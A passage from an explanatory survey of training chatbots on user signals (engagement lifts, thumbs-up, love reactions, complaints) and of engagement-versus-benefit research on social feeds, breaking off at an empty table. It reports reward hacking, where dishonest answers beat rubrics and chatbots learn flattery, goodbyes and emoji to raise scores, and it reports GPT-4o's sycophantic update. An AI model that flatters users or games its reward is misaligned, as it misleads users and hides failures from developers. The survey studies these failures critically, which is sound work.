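All these results depend on a gold judge, which is also a proxy, though a better one. The judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so they still made mistakes.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of final judge can matter. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. An honest answer had to admit this. Another model then tried to write a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as an honest one, and succeeded on 8 to 26 per cent of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics.

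A final judge decided which of these answers were dishonest. On a harder set of 45 questions, the researchers kept one model's rubrics, the answers and the scores the same and changed only the final judge's set-up. They counted 15, 34 or 30 successful attacks, depending on the set-up. Comparisons that use the same final judge are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate of reward hacking.

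A gold score can also rise for the wrong reason, as it did in the experiment with reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues found the trick by reading the policy's outputs, and it appeared consistently in the 100 examples they inspected.

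## User behaviour as a reward for chatbots

A company whose chatbot is already in use can also learn from whether its users keep chatting, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, complain, or come back the next day. These reactions come from the people the chatbot is meant for, and a company with a popular chatbot can collect millions of them without hiring judges. It can combine them into a numerical measure of engagement. But this measure describes what a group of people did over several days, and training needs a score for each reply.

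### From a week of use to a single reply

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They define two measures of engagement. Breadth is the share of periods in the test week, such as days, in which a user engaged at all, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is a user's total engagement over the week, averaged over only those who engaged. Meta reports both as a lift:

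lift (%) = 100 × (average with new model / average with old model − 1)

Each measure can mislead on its own. Suppose 50 people send 20 messages each, and after a new model is introduced they all continue to do so, while ten new people send five each. Depth, measured as the average number of messages per person, falls from 20 to 17.5, although nobody is using the chatbot less.

Neither measure is tied to a single reply. A user who read 100 replies in a week may have come back because of a joke in one of them, or for a reason unrelated to the chatbot. Working out which replies contributed to the outcome is called credit assignment.

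In principle, a company could use each user's weekly message total as the reward for every reply that user received. With enough users, the policy-gradient update would be right on average, but it would be extremely noisy. Suppose a better reply to one message raises a user's weekly total by 0.1 messages, while totals vary between users with a standard deviation of 50. The company would need about two million users for each version of the reply for the gain to equal two standard errors. If a new model makes the same gain in each of 100 replies and the gains add up, the total rises by 10 messages, and the company needs only about 200 users per version.

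Engagement is therefore much more useful for comparing whole models than for grading replies. Companies do this with an A/B test, giving the new model to randomly chosen users and comparing their engagement with that of users who have the old one. But an online essay, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, estimates that an A/B test provides a single bit of information per proposed update, which is far too little to train on.

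Nie and colleagues give a different reason for not optimising engagement directly. They call the metrics "inherently non-differentiable". This can't be the main obstacle, because GRPO, which Meta later adopted, doesn't need a differentiable reward. A reward model helps because it scores every reply immediately.

### How Meta trained for engagement

Meta built 15 versions of its model between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight to users. The development cycle worked as follows:

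1. Collect conversations. Meta sampled recent chats by users and by its own testers, after filtering them for safety and privacy. No character could supply more than 3 per cent of the sample.
2. Rank replies. Annotators read a character's description, the conversation and two possible replies, and chose the more engaging reply. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote some bad replies. Meta filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emoji.
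3. Train reward models. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the rankings provided the main reward. Other models learned from live data to predict what a user would do next, such as continue the chat within ten minutes or press thumbs-up.
4. Train the chatbot. It first learned to imitate the highest-scoring of several candidate replies. A short round of DPO then fixed urgent problems of safety and style, and reinforcement learning raised the preference model's score.
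5. Test the result. After automatic checks, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10 per cent of traffic on each version.

The reward thus came mainly from annotators' opinions of what is engaging, and users' behaviour decided whether the new version was better.

Seven of the eight released versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. Because Meta assigned users at random, this is good evidence that people used the new versions more. It is weaker evidence that the reward caused the increase, because each version changed several things at once. For example, letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7 per cent in version 9, and breadth rose another 2.1 per cent in version 10, partly because characters began sending pictures unprompted. A week-long test is also too short to show whether the novelty wears off, and more use doesn't necessarily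 leave users better off.

Two further A/B tests isolated parts of the training. A model trained with GRPO had 1.5 per cent more breadth than one trained with an online form of DPO from the same starting point and data. Training on recent conversations, instead of ones with older versions of the chatbot, increased depth by 10.6 per cent and breadth by 1.6 per cent.

The reward model also needed recent data. When annotators chatted with the characters live, reward models correctly predicted their choices in later batches only 50 to 55 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. Training on the newest batch raised accuracy on that batch from 55 to 67 per cent.

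Annotators often disagreed about which reply was more engaging, so Meta tested how much this mattered. Three people labelled each pair of replies, and Meta trained a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair. The model matched other single labels 60.2 per cent of the time, barely above the 59.0 per cent of an untrained baseline. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it scored 71.0 per cent and the baseline scored 66.8 per cent. The model had improved despite the disagreement in its training labels, but disagreement in the test labels hid most of that improvement.

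Training for engagement had mixed effects on other abilities. Characters broke their instructions in 26.6 per cent of test replies in version 2 and 5.8 per cent in version 8. But version 7 scored 50.5 per cent on competition mathematics, compared with 68.0 per cent for Meta's baseline Llama model.

### The version that failed

Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05 per cent and lowered depth by 2.9 per cent, although the reward model had predicted a great success. On users' conversations, the model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for the successful versions. On conversations from Meta's own testers, the figure was only 43.7 per cent.

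Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised, pushing the chatbot towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60 per cent, with a maximum of 65. Versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, and engagement rose again. One failure and three successes are weak evidence for an exact threshold, but the warning is useful because a company can check these win rates before any users see the new model.

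Version 12 also used far more emoji than earlier versions, which Meta corrected in later ones. But emoji can't be the whole explanation, because version 11 also used many and raised depth by 18.2 per cent.

Removing the reward for a habit like this doesn't always stop it. In one experiment, the researchers deleted every emoji before the reward model read a reply, so emoji couldn't raise the score. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so Meta had to clean up the training prompts as well.

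### Why Meta did not reward thumbs-up directly

A thumbs-up seems to solve the credit-assignment problem, since a user attaches it to one reply. Meta's models for predicting a thumbs-up or a continued chat also largely agreed with its preference model about which version was better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made such predictions unsafe as a direct reward:

- Users rarely press thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer, so the model learns to prefer long answers to useful questions.
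- Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. The model learns to reward flattery.
- Some kinds of chat attract more positive reactions than others. Romantic role-play and image requests have very different rates, so the model can predict reactions by recognising the kind of chat without judging the reply.
- A user who was already happy is more likely to react well to the next reply, whatever its quality.

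GRPO should partly protect against the last two biases, because a bonus for a happy user or a romantic chat is the same for every reply in a group and cancels out. But the reward model has still learned little about the replies themselves. The first two biases don't cancel, because one reply in the group may ask a question while another gives a long answer or says good night.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Meta uses the predictions only as extra scores when it chooses replies for the chatbot to imitate.

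### Training on love reactions

Another group at Meta did train directly on a user signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "love reactions", the hearts that Meta AI users can choose after pressing and holding a chatbot reply. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies receive one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because users who send more of them are more likely to return. If the share of replies that a user gave a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and come back. The researchers didn't train directly on return visits, and they caution that such long-term signals are much harder to predict from a reply.

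The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a love reaction (a heart). A random sample of that size would have contained only about 1,000 replies with hearts, so they added more until these made up 10 per cent of the data. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of love reactions. None of those versions had been trained directly on the reward model's score.

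The researchers then trained three models that differed only in how much weight the love reward had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, each model answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on love reward | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

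As intended, the training led users to send 9.7 per cent more hearts. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.7 to 18.7 per cent, because the baseline received only about 1,000 hearts even with a million prompts. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user may write many of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The models had also learned to say goodbye. Users tend to send a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. In one conversation, the model with the highest love weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both love-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Frequent goodbyes will probably shorten conversations, so training a chatbot to earn more hearts could lower other measures of engagement.

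More subtly, replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The love reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

Han and colleagues consider the lower weight a reasonable compromise. They also suggest counting the love reward only when the helpfulness score is high enough, instead of adding the two together, but they did not test this.

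### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

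The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the sycophancy worse. Changes to how ChatGPT remembers users may also have contributed.

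A simple calculation shows how harmless-looking changes can combine this way. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted approval gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the two replies score

honest = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering = 0.6 + 0.2w

The honest reply scores higher than the flattering one as long as w is below one third. If three changes each add 12 percentage points to w, the flattering reply scores higher only if all three are made. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights or an experiment that removes one change at a time, so its account of the cause is plausible but unproven.

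OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive test results and released the update.

The A/B test was a weak check for flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. If people tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well on ratings and preferences, and may do well on use. The test therefore shared the bias of the reward it was supposed to check. The expert testers were useful because they judged something other than their own satisfaction.

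By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI has said and done since

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to block a release over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B tests look good. An OpenAI employee wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

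In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback, but gave no details. It said it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return each day, week or month. Return visits depend less on how pleasing a single reply is than a thumbs-up does. But they bring back the credit-assignment problem, and a user may return because the chatbot flatters them.

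Later reporting suggests that user signals had a larger role in GPT-4o than the thumbs-up reward alone. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, described a method that OpenAI internally called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People involved in the training credited this method for much of GPT-4o's popularity. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

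Comparing pairs of answers avoids some of Meta's four biases, because both answers come at the same point in the same conversation. It can't remove a preference for flattery, because that preference affects which of the two answers users choose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called for "better use of user signals" in a December 2025 memo to staff, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

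### Feedback inside conversations

Users also react in words, for example by writing "that's wrong", asking for a shorter version or repeating the question. These messages usually refer to the previous reply and often explain what was wrong with it, so they carry more information than a thumbs-down.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled about 100 real conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' messages in later turns. Most of it was negative. The rare praise was sometimes misleading, because some users praised a model for agreeing to a harmful request. Feedback was also hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of it in the fully labelled conversations.

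The researchers then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn a complaint, either after seeing the complaint or from scratch. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on these new answers, using conversations from two collections. Models trained on the answers informed by complaints scored higher on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, in three of four comparisons and level in the other. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, they scored lower in all four. For example, one model scored 51.7 when trained on answers written from scratch and 31.8 when trained on answers informed by complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unstated wishes may make it worse at following clear instructions.

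In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is useful and that automatic judges miss its benefit. They asked models to improve flawed answers with and without feedback, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro check whether each revision had fixed the problem.

| Answers and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
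|---|---|---|
| Deliberate errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Deliberate errors, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

They then took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked the same judge which revision was better overall. For real complaints, it chose the corrected answer 34 per cent of the time when Gemini had written the revisions and 54 per cent when Qwen had. Ties counted as mistakes, so 34 per cent isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but it is far too low for a reliable test. The benchmark scores in Liu and colleagues' study also came from a language-model judge, so they may understate the value of the complaints.

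The evidence from deliberate errors is stronger than the evidence from real complaints, because human checks agreed well with the judge about whether deliberate errors had been fixed (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only weakly for real complaints (0.24). A model can also be expected to fix more problems when somebody points them out. The study tested revisions of single answers, and a model that revises well after a complaint still has to learn to avoid similar problems in later answers.

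Real complaints also need filtering, because some apply only to the person who made them. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove such feedback. The model kept 48 per cent of the complaints.

### Credit for individual words

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' follow-up messages without first turning them into labels or new answers. Their method asks how likely the model would have been to write each token of its reply if it had already seen the user's next message. Each token's advantage is

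log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. When the model is also given the complaint, the probability it assigns to "YES" might rise from 0.60 to 0.66, an advantage of about +0.1. The probability of the comma that starts the explanation might fall from 0.50 to 0.05, an advantage of −2.3. Training then discourages the explanation and slightly encourages the answer. If the user's next message is unrelated to the reply, the probabilities should barely change, and the model learns little from it.

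The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, rising from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 13.7 to 16.2 on creative writing. Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on difficult technical prompts, and the gains for two Olmo models were mostly small. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary conversations can improve a model. The replies in the data came from older OpenAI models, so the trained models learned from reactions to other models' answers. Reactions to their own answers might help more.

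The method assigns credit precisely, but it still relies on the user's opinion. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method raises whatever reward the user has in mind. If a user objects to an accurate correction, the model would presumably learn to correct people less.

### When users thank a chatbot that has failed

Users can also approve of a reply because they don't know it is wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with simulated users and very small models. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a separate model read the users' reactions. At night, the first model trained on the attempts that users seemed to approve of.

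In a simulated online shop, users knew whether they had received the right product, but some politely thanked the model for trying even when it had failed, then left. One version of the reader counted these thanks as approval. Three of five models learned from one to three of these failures on the first night, and their scores fell almost to zero and stayed there. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five models trained with it did nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes. Their performance then declined over the next six weeks, for reasons that remain unclear.

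Reading customers' reactions more accurately didn't help in a customer-service test, where the result of each task was in a database that the customer couldn't see. The customers' thanks were sincere and the reader understood them correctly, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate across all tasks fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Training on failed conversations probably explains only part of this fall, because models trained on the true outcomes also fell, from 23 to 13 per cent. The difference was clearest on airline bookings, which both groups had trained on: models trained on the true outcomes finished at 35 per cent, and those trained on customers' thanks at 2 per cent.

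## Why engagement and user benefit come apart

Customers who thank a chatbot that has failed don't know what went wrong. But people also spend time on things they know aren't worth it. Most of the evidence for this comes from social media feeds, because companies were tuning them for engagement long before today's chatbots existed.

A recommender is software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. It typically predicts how likely the user is to click, like, share or keep watching, gives each prediction a weight, and ranks items by the total. Twitter's recommender used ten such predictions in April 2023. Ranking this way assumes that what people do shows what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference.

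### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. If a guest empties the bowl, the host can't tell from that whether the guest wants more chips or hopes the host will move the bowl out of reach.

Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a deliberate self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to continue. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe the situation:

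- v is the average worth of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could gain elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self is still interested.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While the deliberate self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing and each costs W, but the user stays for as long as the items keep hooking the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average. The totals are

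items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the deliberate self never opens the app and both totals are zero. With W set to 1, five feeds might compare as follows:

| Feed | v | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More pull | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More lasting interest | 2 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
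| Padded content | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Even more pull | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Adding pull and adding lasting interest both raise the session from five items to nine. A company that sees only session lengths can't tell them apart, although adding pull removes four fifths of the user's benefit and adding lasting interest nearly doubles it. Padding harms even a user without an impulsive self, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either have more pull or hold the user's interest longer with less valuable content.

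If a company can change only the pull, the most engaging feed leaves the user with no net benefit. In this example, that happens when p is 5/6 and the user views ten items. With any more pull the user quits, so engagement would climb steadily as the company increased the pull, then collapse.

Pull isn't always harmful, because exciting content may also be worth more. If v equals 2 + p, the net benefit rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p is 0.55, then falls. If no content has much pull and all of it is worth about the same, maximising time spent comes close to maximising benefit. Whether use is evidence of value therefore depends on the content a company has to choose from.

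The model treats the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones, so it gives no weight to pleasure that only the impulsive self feels. Some people would dispute that choice. The model also assumes that the company wants to benefit its users, so its results show that good intentions aren't enough when a company can measure only engagement.

### Value that a click doesn't record

Ranking by engagement can also fail users who have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a user who repeatedly sees two items and picks the one they value more, or neither. Everyone moderately likes popular items. Niche items delight a few users and disappoint the rest. Engagement is how often the user picks an item, and utility is how much they value what they pick.

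Suppose a popular item is worth 1 on average and picking nothing is worth 0. A niche item is worth 99 to one user in 100, the fan, and −1 to everyone else. Users offered two popular items pick one 84.5 per cent of the time. Replacing one of those items with a niche item lowers this to 75.5 per cent for most users and raises it to nearly 100 per cent for the fan. The fan gains far more utility, but engagement can't exceed 100 per cent, so it rises by only about 15 points. Preference labels similarly don't measure how strongly people feel.

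Besbes and colleagues proved that if fans of niche items are rare enough, a recommender maximises engagement by never showing those items. Their alternative policy starts by showing each user one item of each type. It keeps doing so for users who pick the niche item and switches to popular items for the rest. Most users see a niche item only once, so they are worse off only briefly, while fans benefit for as long as they stay.

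The results depend on the platform's patience, which the model expresses as a discount factor (closer to 1 for a more patient platform).

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform can thus achieve nearly the highest possible engagement and utility without measuring utility. The gain is so large because the model makes the extreme assumption that fans are vanishingly rare and value niche items enormously. In simulations with less extreme values that the platform didn't know in advance, trying niche items still raised utility with little loss of engagement when the value was concentrated among few users. But the model assumes that people pick what is best for them, so this policy wouldn't protect them from content they find hard to resist.

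### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users what they thought of tweets from their own feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one.

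The chronological tweets already reflect whom people chose to follow, so the difference between the two sets shows what the ranking added. These are the average differences, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also favoured tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to a political out-group, both by 0.24. The tweets it selected made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). Readers also felt a little happier (+0.12), so the ranking amplified emotion in general, but it amplified anger the most.

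Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with this ranking than with a chronological feed. The ranking therefore raised use while choosing political tweets that people said they wanted less. For tweets overall, people slightly preferred its choices, which is evidence against the idea that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want. The study covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

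### Quality signals in the short and long run

Many platforms also use quality signals, such as a classifier's estimate that a post is clickbait. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, gathered evidence from a workshop with people from seven large platforms and from public and leaked documents. In several cases, the short-run and long-run effects on use had opposite signs:

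| Change | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks as a goal (2012) | Clicks fell | More users stayed |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality signals for a random group | Views of posts up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |

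Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short could easily have favoured the feed that people ended up using less. The figures come from the companies themselves and measure use rather than benefit. Adding a quality signal also raises the problem of construct validity again, because someone has to decide what counts as trashy.

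In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternative rankings without the platforms' involvement. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their usual Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to have a browser extension alter them for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The five alternatives promoted content such as constructive discussion and news from credible outlets. On average, they reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's own ranking did not maximise the time these people spent there.

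The alternative rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 standard deviations, but people also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038. Most of the decline in experience came from the rankings that added news or challenged political stereotypes. A feed that is better for society may be less pleasant to read. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so most people's main feeds did not change.

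### Asking users directly

Companies can survey users about what they value instead of inferring it from clicks. Few users answer, so companies train a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system for short videos that surveys randomly chosen users about how well a video matches their interests. Users agreed with 48.3 per cent of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules, compared with 63.2 per cent of those identified by the survey-trained model.

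Meta then gave videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and demoted those with low predicted interest. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. Asking people what they want evidently doesn't have to reduce use. But the rise in ratings is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks, since Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same survey question.

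Survey predictors have several weaknesses:

- They can be inaccurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers.
- They rely partly on engagement. Meta's model takes the main recommender's engagement predictions as inputs, so it may struggle to separate pull from worth when those predictions look alike.
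- People who answer surveys differ from those who don't. Companies can give more weight to under-represented groups, but only for differences they have measured.
- The wording affects the answer. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that most answers are 4 or 5 out of 5. YouTube has used a scale that runs up to "absolutely outstanding" for this reason.

Companies can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

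### Rewarding return visits

Companies could instead reward whatever brings people back. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) reports that platforms' leaders already care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for it. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning to raise retention directly.

The two-selves model gives a reason to trust visits more than session length, because the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. Suppose users differ in what else they could be doing. Anyone whose alternative is worth less than 2 per item will visit the original feed in the example, but with p at 0.8, only people whose alternative is worth less than 1.11 will. A company that tracked both visits and session length would see some users leave while the rest stayed longer, and could suspect that users found its content too hard to stop consuming.

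But a return visit shows only that the expected benefit is above zero. In the model, a user who gains 1 from each session returns just as reliably as one who gains 9. A video embedded in a friend's message can also draw someone in before they have deliberately decided whether to visit. Retention is also slow to measure and noisy. Cunningham and colleagues report that finding the ranking weights that maximise retention would take many large, long experiments, while estimates from ordinary usage data are biased because users differ in unrecorded ways.

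In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tried to get around the delay by asking users how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding their answers to a model that predicted next-day return raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Asking whether a video was worth the user's time, or matched their interests, produced no significant improvement.

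In a 14-day test, ranking with predicted answers to the new question raised sessions per user by 0.03 per cent and cut "not interested" feedback by 2.6 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish long-run value. The question may also be a poor measure of benefit, because it was chosen for how well it predicts return. Someone who regrets their habit but expects it to continue should honestly answer "very likely". The finding that "worth your time" didn't predict return could equally mean that people come back to things they don't consider worth their time.

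### Letting users change the feed

User controls, such as a button for seeing less of something, let people state their preferences directly, but Cunningham and colleagues found that on most platforms only a few per cent of people use any control besides following accounts. Defaults also have a large effect. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. A setting that few people change is therefore weak evidence of what most people want.

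The rare signals can still be useful. Facebook trained a model to predict when a user would dismiss a post, and using it in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 per cent and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. But some people report or dismiss posts to harm a rival or a cause, so platforms have to limit how much any one person's actions count.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a test in which a platform inserts a suggested break into the feed, so users don't have to find a setting. The break gives the deliberate self a chance to take over. If many users leave at that point, the impulsive self had probably been keeping them there. But users might also leave because the break annoys them, so the result still needs interpretation.

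### The case for engagement

Alternatives to engagement have biases too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by what the participant said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may ask for a feed that flatters their politics as readily as they click on one. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided this problem, but it adds the designer's judgement to the user's. The experiment also had few tweets to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked about half of them.

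Engagement also contains information about value, particularly when it takes effort. Participants in the workshop generally found that long comments, bookmarks and new follows predicted user retention better than quick reactions did. People also use platforms less when engagement ranking is switched off. In experiments in 2020, a mostly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months.

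People may spend less time on a chronological feed because it is easier to stop scrolling or because they value it less. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users with chronological feeds were also less likely to keep coming back, with effects lasting months or years. If the deliberate self controls return visits, this suggests that many people valued the ranked feed more. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the platforms' ordinary rankings also used quality signals. In the 2020 experiments, switching Facebook users from the ordinary feed to a chronological one increased views of content from untrustworthy sources by 70 per cent.

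## Goals that change during training

Surveys, clicks and return visits all measure what people want at a particular time, and people may want something else by the time training ends. Suppose a viewer compares two openings for a product demo, a flashy trick and a plain explanation. In January she prefers the trick, and in June she prefers the explanation. Apart from random error, there are three possible reasons:

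- Drift: every competitor has copied the trick, and it now bores her.
- Learning: after watching thirty demos, she has realised that she mainly wants to understand the product.
- Influence: the company has used its demos to persuade her that flashy openings are dishonest, because plain ones are cheaper to make.

The labels are identical in all three cases. If her taste has drifted, the company should follow the June label. If she has learned what she wants, the June label is also better evidence of what would have suited her in January. If the company changed her mind, it is unclear whether the June label should count at all.

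### Forgetting old labels

A company has to give old labels less weight if it wants its model to keep up with changing tastes. The simplest method is a sliding window, which uses only labels from the last few weeks.

Suppose 100 viewers compare the two openings each week. The share who prefer the trick has been falling by one percentage point a week and is now 48 per cent, so the company should switch to the explanation. A window of w weeks produces two errors, in percentage points:

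lag = (w − 1) / 2

random error = 5 / √w

The lag arises because the labels in the window are (w − 1)/2 weeks old on average. The random error is the standard error of a share near one half, estimated from 100w labels. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the lag error and the random error.

| Window | Average estimate | Lag | Random error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
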